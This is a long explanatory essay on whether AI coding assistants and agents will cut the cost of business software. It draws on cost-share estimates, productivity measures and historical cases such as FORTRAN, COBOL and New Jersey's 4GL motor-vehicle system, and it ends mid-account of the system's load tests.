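# Will AI lower the cost of writing business software? The record of past programming tools and the evidence so far

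## What business software costs and how programmers' output is measured

Business software runs an organisation's operations and keeps its records. Examples include systems for payroll, billing, vehicle registration and securities trading. Some organisations write their own, which statisticians call own-account software. Others commission a supplier to write a system for them alone (custom software) or buy a standard product sold to many customers (packaged software). Since the 1950s, makers of programming tools have promised more software from each programmer and cheaper systems for the buyer. They made this promise first for compilers, and later for fourth-generation languages, computer-aided software engineering and low-code platforms. They now promise the same of coding assistants, AI tools that suggest or write code while a programmer works, and coding agents, which carry out a programming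 task over many steps by running commands and editing files.

Such a tool makes a billing system cheaper only if coding gets faster, each programmer then produces more finished software, each unit of that software costs less to produce, and the supplier charges less for it. Some or all of the saving can be lost at any of these steps. How much is lost depends on what the buyer is paying for besides code, and on what counts as a unit of software.

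### What the bill consists of

*Perspectives on Software Engineering*, a 1978 survey article by Zelkowitz, explains the stages of a project using a payroll system, an example that still works. In requirements analysis, the company decides whether to pay people in cash, by cheque or by bank transfer, what the system may cost, and how much risk of error or fraud it can accept. The specification then sets out which employee records the computer holds, in what format, and which rules it applies for tax, insurance and pension deductions. Designers divide the job into modules, programmers write them (the only step that counts as coding), and testers check them individually and then together.

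The company then has to put the system into use. Somebody converts the old records to the new format, sometimes with a program that runs once, and the company may run the old and new systems side by side for a while. In *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a guideline drafted in 1983 for IBM's own sites, Albrecht also counted staff training and the hours future users spent on design, whichever department they belonged to. A budget that covers only the programming department leaves those hours out.

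After software is delivered, it needs maintenance, which includes repairs, changes, upgrades and adaptation to new laws and machines. Fixing faults is the smaller part of this work. The management researchers Lientz and Swanson surveyed 487 organisations from late 1977. Staff spent about half their time on maintenance, and only 21.7% of that effort went on faults, according to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. In a smaller pilot survey, 60% of maintenance effort had gone on enhancements, better documentation and more efficient code.

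### How much of the bill is coding

Published estimates of coding's share of software work run from 7% to almost 30%, or up to about half if testing is included. The older estimates include one by Zelkowitz, another by Basili and Zelkowitz (1979), and a survey by the software company Ready Systems that the trade publication Tech Monitor reported around 1990. *The Grady Experience* reproduces another estimate, from Hewlett-Packard. The newer figures come from asking developers how they spend their week. They appear in *Time Warp* (2025), *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), Bain & Company's *Beyond Code Generation* (2024), and *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which cites two industry surveys.

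| Source | Share of what | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zelkowitz, 1978 | effort over the whole life of large systems | 7% |
| Basili and Zelkowitz, 1979 | effort up to delivery, large projects | 20% |
| Tech Monitor, c. 1990 | total project cost, maintenance included | 7% |
| *The Grady Experience* | cost over the whole life, sorted by kind of work | 18% |
| *Time Warp*, 2025 | developers' week | 11% |
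| *Knowledge Activation*, surveys of 2024 and 2025 | developers' week | 16% |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, 2026 | developers' week | 29% |
| Bain & Company, 2024 | developers' time, testing included | about half |

The two 7% figures for coding are almost certainly the same figure, so neither confirms the other. Ready Systems put maintenance at 67%, testing at 15%, requirements, analysis and design at 11%, and coding at 7%. Zelkowitz's chart, twelve years older, has 67% for maintenance, 8% and 7% for two kinds of testing, 3%, 3% and 5% for requirements, specification and design, and 7% for coding. Two independent surveys would not agree on every number. Teachers passed the chart on as well. A University of Rochester slide, *Software Engineering*, keeps the 67% but has coding at 5%, and its seven percentages add up to 103.

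The 67% figure is also doubtful. Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) used data on IBM mainframe software to estimate that maintenance costs on average 0.81 times as much as development, which would make it about 45% of the lifetime total. The post attributes the higher figure to survivorship bias. Most applications are retired early, after little maintenance, but a few last for decades, so the systems in use on any given day are mostly the ones that are expensive to maintain. About half of those have already cost more than five times as much to maintain as to build. The post's estimate assumes the same maintenance cost every year, a weakness its author acknowledges in the comments. Other evidence is mixed. Basili and Zelkowitz knew of projects where development was only 20% of the total, whereas Zelkowitz (1988) found maintenance of NASA's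 flight-dynamics software too small to matter.

Maintenance's share depends as much on definitions as on data. IBM's guideline treated an enhancement as a new development project, so only support and fixing counted as support. If the 60% of maintenance that the pilot survey attributed to enhancements and similar improvements is reclassified as development, maintenance drops from 67% to 27%. Coding's share also depends on definitions, because maintenance includes coding. The 7% covers only code written before delivery, which is about a fifth of the work up to that point. If maintenance has a similar mix, coding is about a fifth of the whole. That is close to the Hewlett-Packard estimate, which sorted the work by kind throughout a system's life but rested partly on educated guesses. The largest item in that estimate was understanding existing programs, at 27%.

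Surveys of how developers spend their week differ mainly in what they count as coding. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, developers spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. The total, 53%, is in line with Bain's figure of half. Developers used AI most for these three activities. But their time is only part of the cost of business software, which also includes analysts, trainers and the client's own staff.

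### What faster coding can save

Let coding be a share s of the cost, and let a tool make it k times as fast. The rest of the cost, 1 − s, stays as it was, and the coding part shrinks to s/k. So:

remaining cost = 1 − s + s/k

With s = 0.3 and k = 2, the remaining cost is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, a saving of 15%. No matter how fast the tool is, the cost cannot fall below 0.7. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computer architecture. The table applies it to three of the shares above.

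| Share the tool speeds up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (the 1978 chart) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 (writing code) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.53 (code, debugging, tests) | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

In the table, savings depend more on how much of the work a tool speeds up than on how much faster it makes that work. A tool that doubles the speed of coding, debugging and testing saves more than one that makes coding five times as fast and speeds up nothing else.

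In a 2024 case described by Bain & Company, developers spent about half their time writing and testing code and reported a 30% improvement in that work, while their organisations saw efficiency gains of 10% to 15%. Speeding up half the work saves 11.5% of total time if that half goes 1.3 times as fast, and 15% if it takes 30% less time. The organisations' gains were therefore about as large as the coding improvement could produce, but many of them failed to turn the hours saved into money.

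The formula assumes that everything except coding stays the same size, but a tool that speeds up coding could also reduce the time lost to communication by allowing a smaller team. Zelkowitz imagined a 50,000-line system due in two years, and programmers who could each write 5,000 lines a year alone but lost 250 lines a year for every colleague they had to keep in touch with. Five programmers could finish on time if they lost nothing to communication, but with those losses the job takes eight. If a tool raised the solo rate by a quarter, to 6,250 lines, five people would be enough even with the losses, so a 25% gain in individual speed would cut the team by more than a third. The numbers are only illustrative, and Zelkowitz warned against using lines of code as a yardstick, but the mechanism is real, and it is the best reason to think that the savings could exceed the table's.

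### Brooks and the tenfold claim

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in Brooks (1986). *No Silver Bullet* divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in the data, the rules and their exceptions, and how these fit together. In a payroll system, that means tax law, union agreements and the format the bank requires, which someone has to get right in any programming language. The accidental difficulties come from how software is produced, such as having to spell out each step in machine instructions or wait hours for a test run. Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, thought the major past advances had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages helped most, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

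Brooks claimed that no single development, in technology or management, would by itself bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Even with k set to infinity in the formula, cutting the cost to a tenth requires s to be at least 0.9, and Brooks did not believe that accidental work still took nine-tenths of programmers' effort. His claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, because a tool that halved the cost of software would not contradict it, and he expected a series of smaller advances to add up to a factor of ten.

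His argument depends on the size of the accidental share, which he estimated by judgement, without measuring it. The only support came from counts of errors. Zelkowitz cited one study in which 64% of errors arose in design and 36% in coding, and another that traced about 73% of errors on the Apollo space project to design. Errors take time to fix, but these counts don't measure hours.

Brooks expected no tenfold gain from artificial intelligence. In 1986 AI meant expert systems and speech recognition, but he gave a general reason, that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". This applies strongly to a tool that only writes code. It applies less to an agent that also reads the existing system, drafts a design and writes the tests, because some of that is essential work and s then covers more than coding. Faster coding can also reduce the essential work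 indirectly, by making prototypes cheaper. Brooks recommended rapid prototypes because he held that clients cannot specify a system properly until they have tried a version of it.

The main reply came from Brad Cox, who designed the programming language Objective-C. In a preface to Brooks's essay, Cox recounts that his disagreement with its conclusion led him to write *No Silver Bullet Revisited* and a book, *Superdistribution*, and to found a company. He argued that software parts are so easy to copy that few people can make a living selling them, and that if makers could charge for each use, programmers would assemble systems from bought components, as manufacturers do.

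Brooks had made part of this argument himself. He wrote that the most radical way to build software is not to build it, and that n users of one program multiply its developers' productivity by n. A company that bought a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but one that bought a $50,000 machine in the 1980s could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit a package. Cox wanted the parts of custom systems to be shared among many users in the same way. Packaged payroll software did get much cheaper because thousands of buyers shared one development cost, without anyone having to program faster.

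### Counting what programmers produce

Every link in the chain after the first depends on some count of output. Most of the evidence on programming tools relies on four measures, each of which can be misleading.

Task time is how long a programmer takes to finish a set piece of work. It suits experiments because researchers can give the tool to some programmers and withhold it from others. But the researchers choose the task, and the measured time usually leaves out review, installation and fixing problems that users report later. Researchers also measure task time inconsistently. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. Task time alone appeared in seconds, hours, percentage changes and answers on a rating scale, so results can often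 be compared only by direction. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive in 71% of cases, against 55% for objective results, so a developer's feeling of having saved time is weak evidence of time saved.

Lines of code are easy to count but hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990), an MIT thesis, cites a list of eleven ways to count them, which differ in how they treat comments, for example. A worse problem is that the count depends on the programming language. Suppose a program takes 1,000 lines and ten days in one language, and 200 lines and five days in another. The second language halves the cost, but the programmer writes 40 lines a day instead of 100 and so appears 60% less productive. The count also depends on the type of program. Zelkowitz quoted about 600 lines a year for a programmer working on operating systems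 and 6,000 for one writing business applications. An AI tool that writes needlessly long code raises the count without benefiting anyone.

Allan Albrecht of IBM presented function points in 1979 as a measure of what a system does for its users, whatever language it is written in. The counter lists five kinds of item: inputs, outputs, inquiries, files the system maintains, and files it shares with other systems. Each item gets a weight between 3 and 15 for its kind and complexity. The counter then rates fourteen general characteristics, such as transaction rate and ease of installation, from 0 to 5, and multiplies the total weight by 0.65 plus a hundredth of the sum of the ratings. For example, a small payroll system with ten average inputs at 4 points, eight average outputs at 5, five inquiries at 4 and five files at 10 has a total weight of 150. If the ratings sum to 45, the multiplier is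 1.10 and the system measures 165 function points.

Albrecht defined productivity as output divided by effort, and unit cost as its reciprocal. By 1983, 17 IBM sites had measured 191 projects, which together produced 137,000 function points in 830 work-years. That is about 165 function points per person per year, or 14 a month, a useful baseline for judging later claims.

Function points depend on the judgment of the people counting them. In Connolley's trial, pairs of counters sized 29 real applications by the same rules. Each count was on average about 10% from the pair's mean, so the two counts typically differed by about 20%. In earlier studies with looser rules, the standard deviation was 30% to 45% of the mean. Connolley concluded that variation between counts may hide a tool's effect if the effect is below 30%. The hours can mislead too. Banker and Kauffman (1992), in *Measuring the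 Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)*, cut one pilot project's result at the bank First Boston from 248 function points per person-month to 149, because its hours had been counted only from technical design, leaving out the planning and analysis that the bank's other projects included. IBM's rules also credited a team with the functions of a purchased application if the team installed it, so a site could raise its programmers' measured productivity by buying software.

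Merged pull requests are currently the favoured measure of programmers' output, and Microsoft used them in its 2026 rollout of coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, merged once colleagues have reviewed and accepted it. Software teams' systems record every one, so the count is complete and easy to collect. But one request may correct a spelling mistake and another replace a billing engine, and programmers can split one change into three. Acceptance also means less if reviewers are overwhelmed. Faros AI's *Bain Technology Report 2025*, a commentary, reported that developers using AI had more merged requests, but also 54% more bugs per developer, 31% more code going live with no review, and more than three times the chance of a production incident per merge. These are correlations, and Faros AI sells analytics software, which gives it an interest in alarming numbers.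 Still, they show how the count could rise without an increase in working software.

### From output to price

Unit cost is total cost divided by the amount of working software delivered. If a tool raises a programmer's output by a fraction g and adds a fraction t to what the programmer costs, then:

new unit cost = old unit cost × (1 + t)/(1 + g)

Suppose a programmer costs $150,000 a year and delivers 150 function points, at $1,000 each. A tool that costs $7,500 a year (t = 0.05) and raises output by 25% (g = 0.25) lowers the unit cost to $840. If the tool is instead an agent billed by the token (the unit of text that AI models process), and the year's bill is $45,000 (t = 0.3), the unit cost rises to $1,040 even with the same gain in output. The tool lowers the unit cost only if g is larger than t. The gain must be in working software, so the cost of repairing defects later has to be counted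 too.

Output per programmer can also rise without the organisation getting more done. In Bain & Company's *Technology Report*, writing and testing code took only 25% to 35% of the time from first idea to launch, so when coding speeds up, work waits at the next stage instead. By 2026, executives in a Bain survey reported 63% higher output per engineer, yet most companies had not seen large enough gains in overall efficiency, according to CIO Dive. In iStart's *AI coding runs into real-world limits*, Bain explains that even code delivered five times faster is not enough unless the business finds uses for it and operations staff can install and support it at the same pace.

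The last link is pass-through, the share of a supplier's saving that reaches the customer as a lower price. A supplier on a fixed-price contract keeps the saving until the contract ends, and a customer who would find it hard to switch suppliers has little power to demand a share. Competition pushes suppliers to pass on more of the saving, and price indexes and contract renewals show how much they pass on. Software that an organisation writes for itself has no price, so a saving there shows up as a smaller budget, a smaller team or more finished projects.

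An example with invented but reasonable numbers shows how a gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller cut in price. A supplier charges $1 million for a system that costs it $900,000, of which programmers account for 60%. A tool doubles the speed of coding, which takes 30% of the programmers' time, and adds 5% to their cost. The cost of the programmers' work on the system then falls by 11%, the supplier's total cost by 6%, and the price by 3% if half the saving reaches the customer. Under more generous assumptions, the tool makes 53% of the programmers' work five times as fast and adds 20% to their cost, and competition forces the supplier to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls by about 17%.

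A lower unit cost also doesn't guarantee a smaller total bill, since buyers tend to order more software when it is cheaper. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million on development and, at Shape of Code's ratio, $810,000 on maintenance over the years. If the cost of building then falls by 20% and the organisation orders 30% more software, development costs $1.04 million. If maintaining each piece costs the same as before, maintenance comes to $1.05 million. The total bill rises by 16%, although the cost per unit falls by 11%.

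## The first compilers: FORTRAN and COBOL

Until 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language, the number codes that a computer carries out directly, or in assembly language, which gives each code a short name. Each line of assembly stood for one machine instruction, and the codes differed between computer models. John Backus led the IBM team that wrote FORTRAN, the first widely used compiler. Backus (1976) recalled in *Programming in America* that a programmer had to fit the program and its data into a tiny memory, cope with peculiar instructions, and use every trick available to make the program fast enough to justify the cost of running it.

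Take a fragment of a payroll program. Gross pay is hours times the hourly rate, and net pay is gross pay less deductions. In assembly language for the IBM 704, the computer for which Backus's team wrote FORTRAN, the calculation takes six instructions (with hours as whole numbers and money in cents):

```
LDQ  HOURS     load the hours into a register
MPY  RATE      multiply by the hourly rate
STQ  GROSS     store the product as gross pay
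CLA  GROSS     clear the accumulator, add gross pay
SUB  DEDUCT    subtract the deductions
STO  NET       store the result as net pay
```

In COBOL, the business language that followed FORTRAN, it takes two statements:

```
MULTIPLY HOURS BY HOURLY-RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY.
SUBTRACT DEDUCTIONS FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY.
```

The COBOL version has nearly twice as many characters, but the programmer no longer has to decide which register holds what.

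A compiler is a program that translates statements like these, written in a high-level language, into machine instructions. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a compiler with six stages, and most of its complexity was there to make the translated program run fast. The first stage read the statements, worked out the order of operations in each formula and removed duplicate calculations. The second produced the instructions for loops and tables as if the computer had an unlimited number of index registers, which are fast counters for stepping through a table. The third merged the instructions from the first two. The fourth estimated which parts of the program would run most often, and the fifth used those estimates to fit everything into the 704's three real index registers. The sixth assembled the finished program.

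### The economic case for FORTRAN

Backus proposed the FORTRAN project to his manager at IBM in late 1953, largely to cut costs. He wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. With half the centre's costs going to programmers and up to half of the rest to debugging, the two together could make up three-quarters of the total. He saw that this share would rise as computers got cheaper.

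IBM's preliminary specification for FORTRAN (1954) split the cost of solving an average problem into four roughly equal parts: analysis, staff time for coding and debugging, machine time for debugging, and machine time for running the finished program. IBM expected FORTRAN to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and so cut the total cost by more than half. A hand-coded program usually had 5 times as many characters as the FORTRAN version, and sometimes 20 times as many.

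The promise depended on how fast the compiled program ran. The table below is based on IBM's four parts, rounded to 25 cents each, and on the assumption that IBM's claim about coding and debugging is true.

| Cents per dollar of hand-coded cost | Hand-coded | Compiled, same speed | Compiled, half speed | Compiled, one-fifth speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Coding and debugging, staff | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
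| Debugging, machine time | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running | 25 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 75 | 150 |

Programmers had good reason to worry about the right-hand column. The "automatic programming" systems of the early 1950s slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Those computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with numbers whose decimal point can move), so programs spent most of their time in slow subroutines. This made other inefficiencies hard to notice. The 704 had the circuits, so a compiler's inefficiencies would be much more obvious. Backus believed that if FORTRAN's programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones, customers might well reject it.

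In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus called the programming of the early 1950s "a black art" and said that almost all programmers firmly believed no automatic system could come close to hand coding. When his team toured the country in late 1954 and early 1955 to describe its plans, most listeners were sceptical because they had already heard too many glowing descriptions of systems that turned out badly. Their doubts had some basis, since the team kept estimating that the compiler was six months away until it shipped in April 1957, after about 18 person-years of work.

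### What FORTRAN delivered

Backus and colleagues described one early job in which a programmer took a one-day course, then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first run gave wrong results, which he traced to one faulty statement and corrected. He estimated that hand coding might have taken three days, plus debugging. The team conceded that a single case chosen by a system's own developers is weak evidence. This case was also not typical, since it produced about 21 instructions per statement, compared with an average of 7 a year later.

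That average comes from Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, which also has the best cost figures of the period. Most sites could not say what their programming cost, but the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of programmers' time and machine time for many jobs in assembly language and many in FORTRAN. Each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. The two kinds of program were about equally long and ran at about the same speed, so the comparison avoids the usual problem with counting lines. But the bureau did not assign jobs to languages at random, and if it used FORTRAN for the easier ones, the true gain was smaller.

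Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem in assembly language. With those shares and a fourfold gain, the formula from the previous section gives a saving of 38% to 56% of the total. IBM's 1954 forecast of a saving of more than half was near the top of the range the records support, even though programmers still had to debug. Backus later described the group as "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging.

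Customers switched quickly. In April 1958, a year after the release, more than half of 26 surveyed sites with a 704 used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that autumn, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so machines of this model.

### COBOL's two aims

FORTRAN was for engineers and scientists. Business programs do little mathematics but handle large files of records, and Backus wrote in 1958 that compilers for them were harder to write. The existing languages were too rigid to describe many business procedures, and data processing had a greater need for compiled programs to run as fast as hand-coded ones.

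In May 1959 a meeting at the Pentagon settled on a common business language based on English. Its designers, a committee called CODASYL, wanted a language that novices could use and managers could read, and they wanted the same program to run on different manufacturers' computers. According to the Computer History Museum (2017), teams wrote COBOL compilers for an RCA computer and a UNIVAC at the same time. In 1960 two different computers compiled and ran the same COBOL program (*Andrew Turley on The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*).

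In practice, COBOL programs were only partly portable. The best evidence is *Cost-Benefit Impact Study on the Adoption of the Draft Proposed Revised X3.23* (Fiorello and Cugini, 1983), a study for the US National Bureau of Standards based on interviews with staff at nine federal agencies and an analysis of 1,068 COBOL programs from eleven. It cites an estimate that only 5% to 10% of the government's COBOL programs fully met the official standard. The standard also had gaps. The 1974 version, for example, did not specify what happened to files still open when a program stopped, so the same program could behave differently on two computers. Even so, the agencies' managers ranked changing the COBOL among the easier parts of moving to a new computer. Converting the data and the job-control code, which tells the operating system how to run each program, gave them far more trouble.

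The readability aim is harder to assess. A manager can follow the two payroll statements above, but the average program in the federal sample had about 1,270 lines, and only a programmer could see how that many lines work together. When Fiorello and Cugini estimated the value of clearer COBOL, they counted the time it would save maintenance programmers and included no benefit to managers. Maintenance programmers probably got most of the benefit of English-like code.

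### How large was the gain?

Later estimates of the gain in output per programmer range from three to five times, but they rest on less evidence than their fame suggests. The best known comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's book of the mid-1970s, which says that a suitable high-level language may raise productivity "as much as five times". Brooks relied mainly on figures from MULTICS, an operating system written mostly in a high-level language. Its programmers produced about as many lines a year as programmers on comparable projects produced machine words, and each line did the work of three to five words. Brooks also cited W. M. Taliaffero, who had found a constant output of 2,400 statements a year. If programmers write statements at the same rate in any language, the gain equals the number of instructions each statement replaces.

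Backus's numbers suggest that the rate is not quite constant. One FORTRAN statement replaced seven instructions on average, but the cost per instruction fell only to a quarter, so a FORTRAN statement cost about 1.75 times as much to write and debug as an assembly instruction. That makes sense, since a statement that does more takes more thought. The *Notes and References* in Brooks's book also cite a lower estimate, a gain of 3 to 1 with wide standard deviations, from a cost-estimation handbook by E. A. Nelson of the System Development Corporation. By the time of *No Silver Bullet*, most observers took the old upper limit as the minimum gain.

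Three to four times is the safer figure. That is still a very large gain for a single kind of tool, but the strongest evidence comes from FORTRAN and may not apply exactly to COBOL and business programs.

### Why the gain lasted

When the first compilers appeared, coding and debugging took half to three-quarters of the money, so making that work four times as fast could save a lot. Fiorello and Cugini, using what they called very limited data, put coding at 15% to 25% of a federal programmer's time in the early 1980s. Making coding four times as fast for those programmers would have saved about 15% of their time. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one includes debugging and machine time, but by then compilers had already removed much of the work they could.

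Almost any program could benefit from a compiler, whatever its purpose. In the 1950s, people used FORTRAN for engineering calculations, and also to play chess, print weather maps and prove theorems in geometry. COBOL brought the same benefit to programs that handled business records, and by 1980 it accounted for about 60% of the federal government's programming work.

The speed penalty also stopped mattering. FORTRAN nearly removed it at the start by producing efficient programs, and cheaper hardware made the remaining penalty unimportant. If machine time in the table above becomes ten times cheaper, the hand-coded program costs 55 cents, 50 of them for people. A compiled program that runs at one-fifth of the speed, which was too expensive at 1954 prices, costs 37.5 cents. Each fall in the price of computing strengthened the case for compilers, including those that produced slow programs.

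Both languages then became standards, which protected what users had spent on programs and training. SHARE, the association of 704 users, soon made FORTRAN its second official language for exchanging programs. By 1961, FORTRAN was available on seven IBM computers, according to the company's *General Information Manual FORTRAN* (1961). American standards for COBOL followed in 1968 and 1974, and the government adopted them as federal standards. IBM had argued in 1954 that the savings would be greatest when a customer had to move its programs to a new machine. A standard language also let customers hire people who already knew it. Because COBOL programs lasted so long, organisations are still converting a huge stock of them today.

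### What a new standard costs

A standard has to change to stay useful, and each change can break old programs. Fiorello and Cugini estimated the cost to the US government of the next version of COBOL, which had about 50 changes incompatible with the old one. Roughly 80% of the programs in their sample used at least one affected feature, or 40% excluding one harmless and very common case.

The estimated cost of conversion was $17.9 million over ten years, in 1983 dollars, and the estimated benefits were $90.2 million. The cost estimate is low because it assumes that agencies would convert programs only when they had to open them anyway, for maintenance or a move to a new computer. Agencies would convert about 70% of existing programs this way, at roughly seven cents a line.

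The benefits are less certain. They consist of $36.1 million from faster development and $54.1 million from easier maintenance, assuming that the new features save 5% of coding time and 1% of maintenance time and that agencies take them up gradually. A 2% saving on maintenance, which the two thought reasonable but could not demonstrate, would add $54 million. Even with no saving on maintenance, the benefit would be twice the cost. But an effect of $100 million over ten years was only about 0.3% of what the government would pay its programmers in that time.

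### Spending and the number of programmers

The savings did not shrink the federal programming workforce. Throughout the 1970s, agencies employed a steady 118,000 to 120,000 staff-years of programmers. At the average salary of $27,800 that Fiorello and Cugini used, that cost about $3.3 billion a year. More than half of the staff at most sites worked on maintenance.

These figures begin after the main switch from assembly language, so they miss the years of fastest growth. In late 1958, only about 60 sites had a 704 equipped for FORTRAN, and about 265 users of the smaller IBM 650 had asked for a version. A little over twenty years later, the US government alone had a programming staff of nearly 120,000 and about 500,000 application programs, more than half of them in COBOL.

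Much of the gain went into writing more software. At the sample's average length, the government's COBOL programs came to about 350 million lines, or about 58,000 programmer-years of work at the 6,000 lines a year that Zelkowitz quoted for business programmers. By the low estimate, programmers would have worked at a third of that speed in assembly language, and the same programs would have taken about 175,000 programmer-years. The difference is roughly a full year's work for every programmer the government had, not counting maintenance, and agencies would probably have left many of those programs unwritten. Compilers were only part of the reason for the growth, because computers were also getting cheaper and each new machine needed programs. Backus had argued in 1953 that cheap computers would make programming the larger part of the bill, and by the early 1980s the government was spending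 billions of dollars a year on programmers' salaries.

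## Fourth-generation languages and New Jersey's motor-vehicle system

By the early 1980s, toolmakers were promising another gain like the one from compilers. The industry numbered programming languages by generation, with machine language first, assembly second, and FORTRAN and COBOL third. Writers disagreed about what counted as a fourth-generation language, or 4GL. Some reserved the term for languages in which the programmer stated the result and left the steps to the computer. Others used it for any language that was higher-level than COBOL and suited to one kind of problem. Most 4GLs on sale were for querying databases and producing reports.

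Suppose a motor-vehicle office wants to know how much it will collect in registration fees in July, county by county. In FOCUS, one of the 4GLs of the period, the request takes five lines:

```
TABLE FILE REGISTRATION
SUM FEE
BY COUNTY
IF MONTH EQ 7
END
```

A COBOL programmer has to spell out how to produce the same report:

1. Describe the registration record field by field, and lay out the headings and columns of the printed page.
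2. Sort the file by county.
3. Open the files, set the running total to zero and read the first record.
4. Skip the record if its month is not July.
5. Check whether the county has changed since the last record. If it has, print the old county's total and set the running total back to zero.
6. Add the fee to the running total, read the next record and return to step 4.
7. At the end of the file, print the last county's total, which is easy to forget, and close the files.

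That comes to perhaps a hundred lines. The 4GL needs only five lines because it keeps its own description of every record and has ready-made routines for sorting, totalling and page layout. Those routines have to work for any report, so they are seldom the fastest way to produce a particular one, and the programmer has little control over them. Like the first compilers, a 4GL saves programmers' time but uses more computer time.

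### Doing without programmers

James Martin, a consultant and former IBM employee who wrote dozens of books on computing, made the boldest claims for fourth-generation languages. In *Application Development Without Programmers*, published in the early 1980s, he argued that computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that many computers would soon have to work without programmers. Companies already had backlogs of requested software that would take years to write. Martin wanted a language simple enough for staff to produce their own reports and small systems. He later proposed that a language should count as fourth-generation only if its users got results in a tenth of the time COBOL took.

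By the formula used earlier, if coding is 30% of the cost of software, doing it ten times as fast cuts the total by only 27%. But Martin also argued that much of the work before coding could be removed. A manager who types the county query herself does not have to explain it to an analyst, wait for a specification and check that the programmer understood it. This works for a report because she knows roughly what the figures should look like and a slow answer does little harm. A system that issues licences to millions of people still needs someone to design the records, check what goes into them and keep everything running while many clerks use it at once. Low-code platforms and AI tools later revived the hope of doing without programmers.

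By 1985 the trouble was familiar enough for INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages* (1985), a market research report, to include a section on misuse.

### New Jersey picks IDEAL

New Jersey tried to build such a system in a 4GL. Its Division of Motor Vehicles wanted a single system for driving licences, vehicle registrations, violations and the related payments. In July 1983 the state chose the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse without inviting other bids, and in November it signed a contract for up to $6.5 million. The division's acting director, Robert Kline, later said the state had skipped bidding because it needed the system quickly to carry out new insurance laws (Asbury Park Press, *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe*, 1985).

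The main participants gave sworn testimony at the New Jersey Assembly's *Public Hearing before Assembly Law, Public Safety & Defense Committee* (1985), held on 8 October. The contract paid Price Waterhouse by the hour, up to the ceiling. William Driscoll, the partner in charge, said the firm's first rough estimate had been well above $6 million and a closer look had lowered it. He did not attribute the reduction to the choice of language. Extra requests then raised the bill, such as when a new law required the division to issue ownership titles for boats. By October 1985 the state had paid about $5.5 million and was withholding another $1.4 million.

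The contract replaced a more cautious plan, under which the state data centre that ran the division's computing would have built the system over four years, with Price Waterhouse advising for $700,000. A state management review had suggested a middle course, in which Price Waterhouse would not do everything at once.

Price Waterhouse chose to write the main system in IDEAL, a 4GL from Applied Data Research (ADR), a software company in Princeton. The testimony only partly explains why. Joseph Farrelly, ADR's director of research and development, said Price Waterhouse had decided to build with the products the data centre already had. The centre had owned ADR's database software since February 1982, and IDEAL worked with it. But the centre bought IDEAL only on 31 August 1983, the month after the state chose Price Waterhouse. The deadline probably favoured a language meant to speed up programming.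 John Singel, the firm's technical adviser on the project, also said IDEAL programs were fairly easy to maintain and change. Donald Bianco, who ran the data centre until the autumn of 1983, did not believe he had ever asked Price Waterhouse for its reasons.

### The warnings

The data centre's technicians tried IDEAL in the spring of 1984. Robert Meybohm, then the centre's acting director, said it used too much of the computer's capacity for a given task. He also thought it too immature for a centre that ran day and night for the police, the courts and the casino regulators as well as the motor-vehicle division. He told Driscoll and Kline that the plan carried considerable risk. According to Meybohm, Driscoll answered that new versions of the software would solve the problems before launch.

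Meybohm gave Driscoll his warning orally, and he was not a neutral witness, because the centre had lost the project to Price Waterhouse. Kline had told the committee five days earlier that nobody in the division knew the system would fail until all of it was in place. But Bianco testified that he too had heard rumblings about IDEAL, and that in autumn 1984 he had told Driscoll to talk to Meybohm "and listen to him". Singel said his firm's regular status reports to the division had covered the problems it found in testing.

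Price Waterhouse brought those tests forward after a chance remark at a progress meeting in late October 1984, when about half the programming was finished. An ADR engineer mentioned that response times might suffer if the state connected a lot of terminals. On another job, with a smaller computer, he had seen trouble at about 80 terminals. In November and December the division's clerks stopped their usual work at three in the afternoon and entered transactions into the new system until eight. Over a series of tests, Price Waterhouse raised the number of terminals from 40 to about 150.

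The system produced correct licences and registrations, but slowly. The data centre aimed to answer within five seconds, but Meybohm recalled, without the figures in front of him, that fewer than one transaction in ten finished within ten seconds. Singel remembered the first results as fair and blamed part of the delay on the test setup, which had all the software on one disk and all the terminals on one line. Once his team had fixed that, a repeat test ran well. The trials also misled the firm, because they came very close to the expected number of transactions but IDEAL turned out to be much more sensitive to the number of terminals connected.

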